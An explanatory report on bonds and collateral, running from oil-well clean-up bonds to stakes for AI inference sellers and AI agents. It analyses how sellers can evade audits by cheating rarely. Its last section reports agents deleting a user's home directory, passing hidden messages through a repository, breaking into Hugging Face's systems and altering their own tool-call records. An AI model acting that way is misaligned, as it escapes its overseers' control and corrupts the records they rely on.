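| Type of bond | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum under the 2024 rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| All of an operator's leases in one state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 |
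| All of an operator's leases nationwide | $150,000 | Abolished | Possible return at $150,000 |

Operators with older bonds do not have to meet the higher amounts immediately. In December 2025 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) moved the deadline for statewide bonds from June 2026 to June 2027, the same as for lease bonds, in *Federal Onshore Oil and Gas Statewide Bonds; Extension of Phase-In Deadline* (2025). Several organisations objected in *Comments on Direct Final Rule* (2026) that the BLM had bypassed the normal rule-making procedure. The comment period on the proposal to cut the minimums closed in August 2026, and the BLM had apparently not issued a final rule by mid-November.

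Even the higher amounts are small for an operator with many wells. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense (2025) gives an average clean-up cost of $71,000 a well, so a $500,000 statewide bond covers seven wells. An operator with 100 wells would forfeit $500,000 by abandoning them all and avoid $7.1 million in costs. Taxpayers for Common Sense also reports, from BLM figures, that the old nationwide bonds covered 295 wells on average and provided $671 a well, less than 1% of the average clean-up cost.

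The BLM argues that low minimums are acceptable because it can ask for more after reviewing an operator's risks, and it plans to review every bond at least once every five years. It could also ask for more before 2024, but a 2019 analysis by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 82% of bonds were at the minimum, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). The office also found that 84% of the bonds it reviewed would not cover the clean-up, according to the BLM's *Final Onshore Oil and Gas Leasing Rule Bonding Fact sheet* (2024).

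The agency has since tightened its reviews and now requires full bond coverage from operators with more than half of their wells idle, so the 2019 figures may overstate the problem. But a review can come too late, because an operator whose wells are running dry may be unable to post a larger bond. The BLM can threaten to deny it new leases, but this has little effect on an operator that is about to close. The BLM acknowledges that lower minimums could weaken operators' incentive to clean up.

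New Mexico's State Land Office, by contrast, raised the minimum bond for companies leasing state land to $150,000 in September 2026, as KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports. Companies could previously post $10,000 to $25,000 to cover what might be hundreds of wells. The office can ask for more from companies that have failed to deal with spills, which ties the bond to conduct. Industry groups dispute the office's authority to impose the rule, and the office has asked a court to confirm it.

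The state also has a large backlog of inactive wells. KRWG reports that there were about 3,300 in August 2026, and that the number had quadrupled between 2016 and 2025. It also reports that the state plugged a record 114 orphan wells (wells with no owner able or willing to plug them) in 2026. The energy analyst Trey Cowan suggests making companies take over one orphan well for each new drilling permit. That might clear some of the backlog, but it would put the cost on firms that are still drilling and would not deter other firms from abandoning their wells.

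### Damage found after the bond is released

A small underground leak may go unnoticed for years, so the longer the regulator holds the bond, the better the chance of finding the leak before releasing it. Suppose the operator gains G now from a hidden violation. Let h be the yearly rate at which inspectors discover such violations, ρ the operator's yearly discount rate, and T the number of years until the bond is released.

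The chance that a violation is still hidden after t years is e^(−ht), so the chance of discovery in a short interval dt is h·e^(−ht)·dt. Losing B at that point is equivalent to losing B·e^(−ρt) today. Adding up these losses from the start until year T gives

expected loss = B · h/(h+ρ) · (1 − e^(−(h+ρ)T)),

and the bond deters the violation if this is at least G. The table uses illustrative rates of h = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05.

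| Years until release | Chance of discovery before release | Minimum bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.8G |
| 2 | 18% | 5.8G |
| 5 | 39% | 2.8G |
| 10 | 63% | 1.9G |
| 20 | 86% | 1.6G |
| Never released | 100% | 1.5G |

Most of the benefit of waiting comes in the first ten years. Even a bond that the regulator never releases has to exceed the gain G, because the operator gets it now and expects to lose the bond later.

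A smaller bond can cost more if it is held for longer. For a gain of $1 million and a surety premium of 2% a year, the two-year bond costs the operator about $230,000 in total and the ten-year bond about $390,000. But the ten-year bond is a third the size, which matters more to an operator that has trouble finding collateral.

The formula applies to a surety bond where the operator eventually repays everything, or to a cash deposit that earns interest at rate ρ while the regulator holds it. If a cash deposit earns no interest, the refund loses value to the operator every year, so the two-year bond has to be 6.1G and the ten-year bond 2.6G. Extending the hold beyond about 11 years then weakens deterrence, because the operator values such a distant refund so little. This is a good reason to keep the money in an interest-bearing account, as Costanza and Perrings proposed.

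Some damage can't be detected for the first few years. If a leak takes five years to reach a place where it can be found, a bond released after two years provides no deterrence, however large it is. The same delay would raise the required size of a ten-year bond from 1.9G to about 3.7G. Logeman (2008), in *The Feasibility of an Environmental Assurance Program in North Carolina*, notes that decades can pass between a pollution release and its discovery, which is longer than many operators stay in business.

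A thorough inspection just before release can replace years of waiting, but only if the damage is detectable by then. With the rates in the table, a two-year bond needs to be only about 1.8G if a final inspection catches half of the violations still hidden. However, the regulator would have to inspect every site.

The operator can also leave early by selling the well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms. After a transfer, wells produce similar amounts of oil and gas but are less likely to be plugged. If the regulator returns the seller's bond at the sale and accepts a minimum bond from the buyer, the money at stake can fall as the clean-up approaches. The regulator could prevent this by keeping the seller's bond until the buyer has posted the full clean-up cost. This would also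 block some sales to buyers who could run an old well more cheaply, but a buyer who can't raise the money to plug a well probably shouldn't be its last owner.

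## Collateral posted by sellers of AI inference

Telling which AI model wrote a piece of text is much harder than checking whether an oil well has a cement plug. Many companies sell inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. A seller can charge for a large model, secretly answer with a smaller or older one, and keep the difference in computing costs. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) cites documented cases in paid markets of false claims about which model was being used.

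A violation by an inference seller is usually a breach of contract rather than a safety violation, but it is a good test of the theory because an auditor can run the job again. It also complicates the theory, because audits sometimes flag honest sellers and a seller can repeat the same small violation thousands of times a day.

### Running the job again

A full re-run costs about as much as the original job, so networks of sellers typically check only a random sample. Each seller posts collateral, called a stake, and loses some or all of it if a check fails. Blockchain developers call this slashing. *Proof of Sampling* (2024) proposed an early protocol of this kind, designed so that sellers profit most by returning the correct output. In *VeriLLM* (2025), the seller commits to a record of the model's intermediate calculations, and a verifier re-runs only a few randomly chosen parts of them.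 Verification costs about 1% as much as the original inference, so the network can check more jobs and require a smaller stake.

An honest re-run may not match the original, because graphics processors (GPUs) can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which sometimes changes the output text. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a system that avoids this by fixing the type of GPU, the software and the random seed. They work for Eigen Labs, which develops the system, so they have a commercial interest in it. In their tests on two machines with the same type of GPU, all 10,000 runs matched exactly, and the controls slowed inference by about 2%. Runs on two different types of GPU never matched.

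A seller on EigenAI publishes an encrypted record of each job, which anyone can challenge within a fixed period if they think it worth the trouble. A committee then re-runs the job and the seller loses its stake if the results differ. With p as the probability of a successful challenge, Alves and colleagues give the condition for deterrence as

(1 − p)G − pB < 0, or equivalently B > G(1 − p)/p.

This version of the basic condition assumes that detection also takes back the gain. However, the caption to the paper's payoff diagram uses the version in which a violator keeps the gain, B > G/p. The right version depends on the fraud. If a seller rigs an AI judge that settles bets, the committee replaces the false ruling, so the seller probably loses what it hoped to gain. If the seller ran a cheap model to save computing costs, it has already saved the money.

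When p is low, the two versions give similar stakes, so the choice between them matters much less than the size of G. Using a cheaper model may save a fraction of a cent on a job, but a false ruling on a large bet could be worth $1 million, and deterring it at p = 0.01 would take a stake of about $100 million.

### When audits flag honest sellers

Suppose an audit wrongly flags an honest seller with probability f. The honest seller loses afB on average, while a cheat gains G and loses adB. Honesty is at least as profitable when −afB ≥ G − adB, which rearranges to

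a(d − f)B ≥ G.

The false-flag rate comes off the sensitivity, so if an audit flags honest sellers as often as it flags cheats, no bond deters cheating.

False flags also make it harder to meet the participation condition. If an honest seller's yearly profit before the costs of the bond is M, it will stay in business only if

afB + kB ≤ M,

where k is the yearly carrying cost per dollar of bond and a is the chance of an audit during the year. The smallest bond that deters cheating is G/(a(d − f)). An honest seller who posts it pays

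fG/(d − f) + kG/(a(d − f)).

The first term is the expected loss from false flags. It does not depend on a, because more frequent audits allow a smaller bond but flag the honest seller more often, and these effects cancel out. Only a more accurate audit reduces this loss.

For an illustration, suppose cheating saves $10,000 a year, d is 0.9 and k is 5%.

| Audit probability a | False-flag rate f | Smallest bond | Yearly loss to false flags | Yearly carrying cost |
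|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | $112,400 | $112 | $5,618 |
| 1 | 1% | $11,240 | $112 | $562 |
| 1 | 10% | $12,500 | $1,250 | $625 |

### Unpaid earnings as collateral

Lin and Zhang propose an Open Inference Market in which people sell inference from their own GPUs. Many owners of a single GPU could not post a large stake, so the market instead holds back each payment for a period such as seven days. If an audit finds that a seller cheated, the seller loses all its held payments and any entry bond, and the market suspends its account. The market selects jobs for audit using a random number published only after the seller has delivered the work, so sellers can't be honest only on the audited jobs.

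The rule for each job is adB ≥ G, where B is the seller's waiting payments plus any entry bond. As B grows, the market can audit a smaller share of jobs. Suppose a seller completes n jobs a day at a payment of m each, and the market holds payments for W days. Then B = mnW. Lin and Zhang assume cautiously that cheating saves the entire payment, so G = m, and the rule becomes

an ≥ 1/(dW).

The left side is the number of audits a day, and the right side does not depend on n. With W = 7 and d = 0.9, the market needs about 0.16 audits per seller per day, or 0.32 with the safety factor of two that Lin and Zhang add. A seller with 2,000 jobs a day needs no more audits than one with 200, because ten times as many jobs put ten times as much pay at risk.

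New sellers have little in unpaid earnings to forfeit, the same problem Akerlof and Katz found with deferred wages. Lin and Zhang's solution is to always audit a new seller's first job, then reduce the audit rate as its unpaid earnings build up. The seller needs an entry bond of only about 11% of one payment. For a seller with 2,000 jobs a day, the market re-runs about 21 jobs before the collateral reaches its full size. This is much cheaper than Akerlof and Katz's remedy of paying workers a premium, but it works only because the market can check a single job thoroughly at any time.

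Lin and Zhang prove that cheating is unprofitable under this rule, but their proof assumes that a seller who cheats on an audited job can't cheat again before the verdict. At 0.16 audits a day and d = 0.9, a seller who cheats on every job lasts an average of seven days before failing an audit. The seller saves up to seven days' pay and then loses seven days' pay, so it breaks even. If the verdict takes another 3.5 days, the seller saves up to 3.5 days' more pay and profits. Doubling the audit rate returns the seller to breaking even, so a verdict that takes half the waiting period uses up the whole safety factor.

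### How low the false-flag rate must be

An honest seller with B at stake loses afB per job to false flags. Suppose it will tolerate losing L per job. The market then needs an audit rate high enough to deter cheating, a ≥ G/(dB), but low enough for honest sellers to stay, a ≤ L/(fB). Both are possible only if

f/d ≤ L/G.

B cancels out, so holding payments for longer does not help if the audit is too inaccurate. Lin and Zhang regard this as their main result. If honest sellers tolerate losing 1% of their income, cheating saves the full payment, and d is 0.9, then f can be at most 0.9%. At f = 0.1%, the market could audit a seller with 2,000 jobs a day at any rate between one job in 12,600 and one in 1,400, but at f = 1% no audit rate works.

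Their deterrence rule leaves out the false flags that an honest seller suffers. If a(d − f)B ≥ G replaces it, the requirement becomes

f/(d − f) ≤ L/G, or equivalently f ≤ dL/(G + L).

In the same example, the correction lowers the maximum f from 0.9% to about 0.89%. The change is small because L is only 1% of G. If sellers tolerated losing 10% of their income, the correction would lower the maximum from 9% to 8.2%. The assumption that cheating saves the entire payment matters more. If cheating saved only a quarter of the payment and sellers tolerated a 1% loss, f could be as high as 3.5%, even with the correction.

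### Measured error rates

Lin and Zhang sent 32 requests to BeeNet, a live network that also delays payment and audits by re-running jobs. Sixteen used settings that should give repeatable answers, and the text was identical within each of the two models they tried. They did not measure d or f, and they note that this sample is too small to estimate a false-flag rate.

EigenAI's tests give a better estimate of f for tightly controlled hardware. With no mismatches in 10,000 runs, f is probably below about 0.03% if the runs are independent, well within the 0.89% limit. But if an auditor re-ran jobs on a different type of GPU and demanded an exact match, it would flag every honest seller. A market for home GPUs therefore needs either an auditor with matching hardware or a comparison that tolerates some differences. Alves and colleagues also tested only honest runs, so they did not measure d.

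Other audits use only the text of the responses. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes an audit that sends 200 requests to a seller. The auditor runs its own copy of the promised model to calculate how surprising each response would be if that model had written it. It then adjusts for settings that affect all the responses, such as the amount of randomness, and counts the responses that still look unusual. The requests cost less than 16 cents in total, and the audit also uses a few minutes of GPU time.

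Across 26 sellers that appeared honest, the audit raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model supplied a tenth of the responses, the audit's detection rate ranged from 0 to 100% across 16 tests, with a median of 99%. These rates come from simulated audits that used real responses. Each rate applies to a batch of 200 requests, so it is not directly comparable with Lin and Zhang's limit for single jobs.

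A seller can also choose how often to cheat. In one test, an older Qwen model supplied some of the short answers sold as coming from a newer model of the same size. The audit caught this 73% of the time when the older model supplied a quarter of the answers, but only 9% of the time when it supplied a twentieth. The false-alarm rate was up to 3.5%. Suppose that the auditor checks every seller once in each period, and that replacing every answer would save $100,000 over the period. The bond needed to deter each amount of cheating is then:

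| Share of answers replaced | Gain G | Detection rate d | Bond needed, G/(d − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $25,000 | 73% | $36,000 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 33% | $34,000 |
| 5% | $5,000 | 9% | $91,000 |

Deterring the smallest fraud requires by far the largest bond, because the detection rate falls faster than the gain as the fraud gets smaller. Auditing individual jobs avoids this problem, since every substituted answer faces the same risk of detection.

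In another test, the older model came from the developer's own platform and wrote longer answers at its default settings. When this model supplied 10% of the answers, the audit never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. If this were the only audit, no bond could deter that substitution.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports another text-based audit, which flagged a seller 78% of the time after it switched to another model, but also 8% of the time after it only adjusted the randomness of the right one. At those rates, the smallest bond that deters cheating would cost an honest seller who had made such an adjustment about 11% of G in false flags. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that earlier methods for identifying a model by its writing miss quantized versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save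 computing costs, and offers a test designed to catch them. *API-TAIL* found that this test never caught a 10% substitution after recalibration to tolerate honest differences in settings, though the comparison used an adapted version of the test.

### When each detection takes only part of the stake

In the Open Inference Market, a seller caught cheating loses its entire stake. Most blockchain protocols take only a fraction, so the seller can continue with a smaller stake. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study what happens if the seller also keeps cheating. Restaking means taking cryptocurrency that already helps secure the Ethereum blockchain and also pledging it as collateral for a second service. All three researchers work at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and list no company affiliation.

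Let s be the share of the current stake that a seller loses each time an audit catches it, and assume audits make no mistakes. Cheating on a single job doesn't pay if asB ≥ G. But a seller who cheats on every job has an expected stake of B(1 − as)^t after t rounds, so its expected loss per round keeps falling while it still saves G each time.

Let δ be the weight that the seller puts on the next round compared with this one, mainly because it may have left the market by then. The discounted total of the savings is G/(1 − δ), and the discounted total of the expected losses is asB/(1 − δ(1 − as)). Cheating forever doesn't pay if the losses are at least as large as the savings, which gives

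asB ≥ G(1 + δas/(1 − δ)).

Dividing by as gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

B ≥ G/(as) + δG/(1 − δ).

The first term is the stake that deters cheating on one job, and the second is the present value of everything the seller could save by cheating in later rounds.

Shang and colleagues use a = 1%, s = 20% and δ = 0.95. The multiplier in the first form is then 1 + 0.95 × 0.002/0.05 = 1.038, which raises the minimum stake from 500G to 519G. This multiplier applies to a seller with one job a day, because they take δ from the chance that a seller leaves on a given day, while a is the chance of auditing a single job. They say that a real seller may answer between 10,000 and a million requests before leaving. At 1,000 jobs a day, with the same daily chance of leaving, the second term is about 19,500G and the minimum stake is about 20,000G, or 40 times the amount that deters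 cheating on a single job. With a stake of 500G, the seller could lose all of it and still keep more than 97% of what it saved by cheating.

Shang and colleagues report that sellers on three protocols, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn, could earn 1.5% to 8% more by cheating than by working honestly. They calculated these percentages rather than observing anyone cheat, and the figures don't follow from the printed formula. With the paper's parameters and δ = 0.95, the formula gives about 0.14% to 0.24% for Sertn, compared with the reported 1.5% to 2.5%, and at most 1.5% for EigenAI, compared with the reported 5.4% to 8.2%. EigenCloud's promotional article *AI Beyond the Black Box* says that Sertn operators stake more for more valuable and riskier tasks.

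The true profit could also be much higher. If cheating saves a quarter of each payment, a seller with 1,000 jobs a day and a stake of 500G would earn about 24% more by cheating. The proof that the simple condition can fail seems sound, but the reported percentages don't reliably indicate how much that failure matters.

### Shang and colleagues' remedy

Shang and colleagues propose a three-part remedy. The protocol audits a seller more often when its outputs or response times look suspicious, and takes a larger share of the stake from sellers with a bad record. It can also slash a stake for a period after the seller asks to withdraw it, though the amount at risk falls steadily. Mine bonds are similarly held after a mine closes, but for longer.

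They tested the remedy in a simulation and checked one of its assumptions on nine pairs of real models. Suspicious signals did increase with the amount of cheating, fastest at low levels. In the simulation, with deliberately weak initial penalties, the remedy cut the profit from the best steady rate of cheating from 13.6% to 6.2%. With penalties they consider typical of current systems, it left a profit of about 3%. When the protocol took at least 30% of the stake for a first offence, steady cheating was no longer profitable.

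The paper's theorem about the remedy is less convincing. In one example, it allows a stake of 0.23 of a payment when cheating saves 0.25 of a payment on every job, so a seller who lost the whole stake on the first job would still be ahead. The theorem also contradicts the paper's earlier proof that any scheme that deters repeated cheating must deter cheating on a single job.

### Making sellers top up the stake

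A simpler remedy would be to make the seller restore its stake to B after each slash. The expected loss from cheating would then stay at asB on every job, so asB ≥ G would be enough again. A seller that refused to pay and left would not come out ahead, because on average it would save G/a before its first detection and then lose sB, which is at least as much.

However, the seller must top up before its next job. If a seller with 1,000 jobs a day and a stake of 500G topped up only at the end of each day, it could cheat all day, save 1,000G and lose about 430G. The table compares the minimum stakes under different rules, using the same illustrative a, s and δ.

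| What happens after a detection | Minimum stake at 1 job a day | Minimum stake at 1,000 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Seller loses 20% and never tops up | 519G | About 20,000G |
| Seller loses 20% and tops up at the end of the day | 500G | About 1,160G |
| Seller loses 20% and tops up before the next job | 500G | 500G |
| Seller loses everything and must stop at once | 100G | 100G |

Shang and colleagues prove that taking the entire stake also closes the gap. They still prefer partial slashing, because a false flag would otherwise destroy an honest seller's whole stake. But with full slashing, the stake could be much smaller. A seller who loses 20% of a 500G stake loses 100G, the same as one who loses all of a 100G stake. If the stake is large enough to deter cheating, partial slashing therefore doesn't save honest sellers any money per false flag, and in this example it ties up five times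 as much capital.

Partial slashing lets a seller stay in business after a mistake. A seller with 1,000 jobs a day and a 1% audit rate faces ten audits a day. If 0.1% of audits produced a false flag and each flag meant expulsion, an honest seller would have to leave the market about once every 100 days. A top-up rule would let it pay 100G and continue, if it had the cash. A protocol could also let a seller that has lost its entire stake post a new one, which would have the same effect with a fifth of the capital.

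## Collateral behind the promises of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act for someone, for instance by sending email, making payments or changing files. An auditor can re-run a job to check whether a seller used the promised model, but this doesn't work for checking whether an agent emailed the wrong person, because running the agent again would send another email, perhaps to a different recipient. The auditor therefore needs a record of what the agent did, and someone has to decide to look at it.

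Users have little recourse when an agent causes damage. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. They propose that the company offering the agent deposit money that it loses if the agent breaks a stated promise. This is closer to a safety bond than to insurance because the company loses its own money.

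### From promise to payout

For example, the provider of an email assistant might promise that the assistant will write only to addresses on a list. The provider registers the promise on a blockchain with a payout of 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) for a breach, and deposits a reserve of 1 ether, enough for ten payouts. The blockchain stores a digital fingerprint of the rule and the list, so the provider can't quietly change them later.

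Each time the assistant uses a tool, recording software logs the action, its inputs (such as the recipient) and the result. It can also log whether the user approved that exact email. The provider keeps the full record, which may contain private data. After every entry, the software signs a fingerprint of the record so far and sends it to the user. It also posts fingerprints on the blockchain from time to time. If the provider or the agent later alters an entry, the record no longer matches the fingerprints.

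A user who suspects a breach files a challenge and posts a small challenge bond. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, who compares it with the fingerprints and applies the rule. If the assistant wrote to an address off the list, the user receives 0.1 ether and gets the challenge bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the challenge bond. A missing or altered record counts as a breach, so the provider gains nothing by withholding it.

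Hua and colleagues tested this with 16 challenges on a live blockchain. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden action from the record before posting any fingerprint of it. The challenge succeeded only with the user's signed fingerprint.

The threat of losing the bond acts on the provider, since the agent has no money to lose. The provider decides how much to spend on preventing breaches such as a forbidden email, though it rarely intends them. Suppose extra testing costs 2 cents a session and cuts the chance of a breach from 1% to 0.2%. If users detect every breach, the testing pays for itself once the payout reaches $2.50. If they detect only one in ten, the payout has to reach $25.

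### How many breaches the record reveals

Hua and colleagues applied their check to recorded runs from three standard tests of AI agents. It detected a breach in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one, or 63.6%. The detection rate rose to 79.8% with software that also logged details such as the user's approval of each action. With or without the extra logging, the check wrongly reported a breach in about 7% of compliant runs.

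The check's detection rate varied widely between kinds of rules, which these averages don't show. The AgentDojo test hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, to trick it into sending money or data to an attacker. The check caught 93% of successful attacks. In τ³-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop and must follow company policy. The check caught 18% of runs with a breach in that test, or 60% with the better records. AgentDojo dominates the average because it supplied most of the breaches. A customer-service provider with ordinary records would need a payout more than three times as large as one with the better records.

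The τ³-bench figures are also less certain because a majority vote of three language models determined which runs contained a breach. Two people reviewed 30 runs and agreed with the models on 27. On ClawsBench, the third test, agreement was 24 out of 30, and the models found only one of the five breaches that the human reviewers found.

Most false alarms arose when a user gave permission in ordinary language. In one run, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and supplied her address, which was not on the approved list. A user could do this on purpose and then claim the payout. The challenge bond would not deter them, because they would win the challenge and get the bond back.

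These figures describe d, the chance that a check finds a breach. They can't be used to estimate a, the chance that a user asks for a check, because the researchers checked every run.

### An evaluator for every job

In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose checking every job under their Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying AI agents. The user puts the fee in escrow, and an evaluator decides whether the provider has earned it. If the agent must handle the user's money before anyone can judge the result, the user can also buy cover from an underwriter, who may require collateral from the provider.

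In their example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. He puts a $2 fee in escrow and pays a $0.20 premium, and the provider posts $1 of collateral. If the evaluator finds a failure the policy covers, such as an unauthorised transfer, the provider can lose the collateral and the underwriter pays Andy's loss up to a limit.

That $1 of collateral would not stop a dishonest provider from keeping the $10. Even if cheating were always detected, the provider would lose only the collateral and the fee and come out $7 ahead, unless somebody could recover the money. Andy is protected because the underwriter covers his loss. In the group's simulation design, the underwriter requires almost no collateral for jobs it considers safe and up to the whole sum for risky ones. It bases the amount on the estimated chance of failure, not on what the provider could gain by cheating.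 The collateral mainly limits the underwriter's losses, and any deterrence is a side effect.

Checking every job keeps the collateral needed for deterrence low, but someone has to pay the evaluator each time. Verifiable Agent Insurance uses a verifier only after a challenge, so it is cheaper to run, but its deterrent effect depends on how often users choose to check.

### When checking is a choice

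Suppose a provider gains G from a violation and forfeits a bond B if it is caught. A user can check a session at a cost c, detects a violation with probability d, and receives a reward R for finding one. Assume that G is less than dB and c is less than dR. If no user checks, providers will violate, which makes checking profitable, so users will start. Once users check often enough, providers comply, and checking loses money. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and its only stable outcome is for users to check some of the time and providers to violate some of the time.

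A provider is indifferent between complying and violating when the gain equals the expected forfeiture, so G = adB. A user is indifferent about checking when the expected reward equals the cost. If providers violate in a share v of sessions, this means vdR = c. Therefore

a = G/(dB) and v = c/(dR).

With illustrative values of G = 10, B = 100, d = 0.8, c = 1 and R = 20, users check 12.5% of sessions and providers violate in 6.25%. The table shows the effect of changing one of these values.

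| Change | Checking rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| Bond doubles to 200, reward stays at 20 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Bond doubles to 200, reward is a fifth of the bond | 6.25% | 3.1% |
| Gain doubles to 20 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Cost of a check halves to 0.5 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Sensitivity halves to 0.4 | 25% | 12.5% |

Doubling the bond halves checking but does not change the violation rate. Users know that providers have more to lose, so they check less, until the expected forfeiture is back to 10. A larger bond reduces violations only if the reward rises with it. Making violations more tempting does not change the rate either, because users then check more.

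The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). He argued that analysts who treat the chance of detection as fixed commit a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", because they model an opponent as though it were the weather. In his game between the police and the public, a heavier penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it. Becker's trade-off between penalties and policing assumes that the authority sets a level of enforcement and keeps to it.

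Tsebelis's result describes an equilibrium that behaviour may take a long time to reach. If the bond doubled and users kept checking 12.5% of sessions, the expected forfeiture would be 20 against a gain of 10. Violations would stop until users noticed that they were no longer finding any. Some users also check for reasons other than the reward, such as to find out where their email went.

Verifiable Agent Insurance gives the user the whole payout, so R equals B. In the illustration, that lowers the violation rate from 6.25% to 1.25%, and doubling the payout would halve it again. However, the challenge bond works against this. The user holds only fingerprints of the record, so a user who hasn't seen the effects of a breach may have to file a challenge to find out whether there was one. Let b be the challenge bond, and assume the verifier never reports a false breach. Filing breaks even when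 vdR = c + (1 − vd)b, which gives

v = (c + b)/(d(R + b)).

With R = 100, a challenge bond of 5 raises the violation rate from 1.25% to about 7%. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues require the bond to discourage unfounded claims but don't say how large it should be. Letting users read their own records before filing would probably be better than fine-tuning the bond's size, because users would then seldom risk the bond on a guess.

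### Dispute bonds on blockchains

Blockchain developers have dealt with the same problem in rollups. A rollup processes transactions outside the main blockchain and posts the results there, and each result becomes final unless somebody challenges it within a fixed period. Both sides of a dispute typically post a bond, and the loser forfeits theirs. If everyone is honest, checkers spend money and find nothing, a problem developers call the verifier's dilemma.

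The attacker also has far more to gain than an honest challenger. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how an attacker whose false result is accepted could take everything the rollup holds. A challenger who defeats the attacker gets none of it. The attacker can therefore afford to spend far more on winning.

A successful challenge cancels the false result, so an attacker who is caught loses the gain, and the bond has to be only G(1 − p)/p, where G is the gain and p is the chance of detection. For a hypothetical rollup that holds $1 billion, the bond would be about $10 million if p is 99% and $1 billion if p is 50%. Rollups therefore rely much more on having at least one active, honest checker than on the size of the bond.

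That checker must also be able to afford the dispute. In a delay attack, dishonest parties prolong a dispute by sacrificing one bond after another. According to *Delay Attacks on Rollups*, a post on the same forum, the developers of the rollup system Cartesi have proposed a protocol in which the honest side's deposit grows only with the logarithm of the attackers' funds. Squaring the attackers' funds would only double the deposit. Without such a limit, a challenge bond that deters nuisance claims can also exclude honest challengers.

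### Auditors who commit to a rate

An auditor that announces a checking rate and sticks to it gets a much better result than users who check when it suits them. In the original illustration, a 13% rate makes the expected forfeiture 10.4, which exceeds the gain of 10, so nobody violates. The checks cost an average of 0.13 per session. When users choose whether to check, the cost is 0.125, but providers violate 6.25% of the time. With a committed auditor, a larger bond saves money in the way Becker described, because if B doubles, the auditor can cut its rate to 6.5% and still deter every violation.

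These checks never find anything, so an auditor paid only through rewards would go out of business, and one with a fixed budget would be tempted to spend it elsewhere. Somebody has to pay for the checks in advance and be able to confirm that they took place. Another option is to plant fake violations. If 6.25% of sessions contained one and finding it earned a reward of 20, users would break even on checking even though every provider was honest.

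*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) checks outsourced inference through random audits and voluntary challenges, and tolerates the small rounding differences between types of GPU. Anyone can challenge a result, and the two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the calculation. In tests on four models, this took the challenger 0.4 to 1.2 times as much computing as the original run.

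Both the seller and the challenger post deposits. User fees pay for the random audits, and a winning challenger receives a share of the seller's forfeited deposit.

Yao and colleagues take the rate of voluntary challenges as given. They show that a challenge is profitable if the seller has cheated, but a challenger has to pay for a re-run before finding out. With the illustrative reward of 20 and cost of 1, challengers would stop challenging if fewer than 6.25% of jobs were fraudulent.

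Random audits that are too rare to deter fraud on their own may do little except replace checks by volunteer challengers. Suppose each job gets at most one check, and deterrence requires checking 12.5% of jobs in total. If audits cover 5% of jobs, challengers check another 7.5%. If audits cover 10%, challengers check only 2.5%. Sellers cheat on 6.25% of jobs in both cases, because challengers would stop checking if fraud became any rarer. When audits alone exceed 12.5%, both fraud and challenges stop.

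Yao and colleagues argue that there is no reason to exclude voluntary challengers, since they add nothing to users' fees. That seems right even when audits are sufficient, because volunteers would have a reason to return if the auditors cut back. A bigger worry is how the system pays its audit committees. Members share a fee if they clear the seller and part of the deposit if they convict. If the part of the deposit is larger than the fee, they have a financial reason to convict an honest seller, and the system relies on most of them resisting it.

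### Conduct outside the record

Even a committed auditor can check only what the record contains. Many agents can use a shell, which runs whatever command they type. In July 2026, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got a file path wrong and ran a command that deleted a user's home directory. Under Verifiable Agent Insurance, the provider could have promised to get approval for that exact command, but the record would not have shown which files the command would delete.

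Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues describe another case in which OpenAI's agents passed messages to each other through a software repository that they were supposed to use only for downloads. These messages would not have broken a promise to contact only approved addresses, since the repository was one. They could have been caught under a promise only to read from the repository, if the record distinguished reads from writes.

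A bond on recorded conduct can also push a provider toward violations that leave no record. Suppose a provider can save 10 by cutting a corner that the record would show, or 7 by cutting one that the record would miss. With no bond, it cuts the first. An expected forfeiture of 12 makes that unprofitable, so the provider cuts the second corner and still saves 7. Recorded violations fall to zero, but the harm may fall only slightly, or even rise. Officials in the Indonesian villages that Olken studied made a similar switch when they hired more relatives after auditors began inspecting the accounts.

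With AI agents, this could happen without anyone intending it. A provider that trains its agent to avoid payouts may end up with one that uses the shell instead of the email tool. Agents already sometimes tamper with records. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The research organisation METR found that agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed.

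The provider could promise that the agent will never use an unrecorded route, so that any unapproved shell command is itself a breach. Baxi (2026) goes further in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, proposing that agents earn money only from tasks with rules that a machine can check. This would rule out open-ended creative work and exploratory research, as Baxi acknowledges. An agent that passed work to another would remain liable for violations, and the second agent would need its own certification. That would close a gap in Verifiable Agent Insurance, which doesn't cover work handed to agents without recording software.

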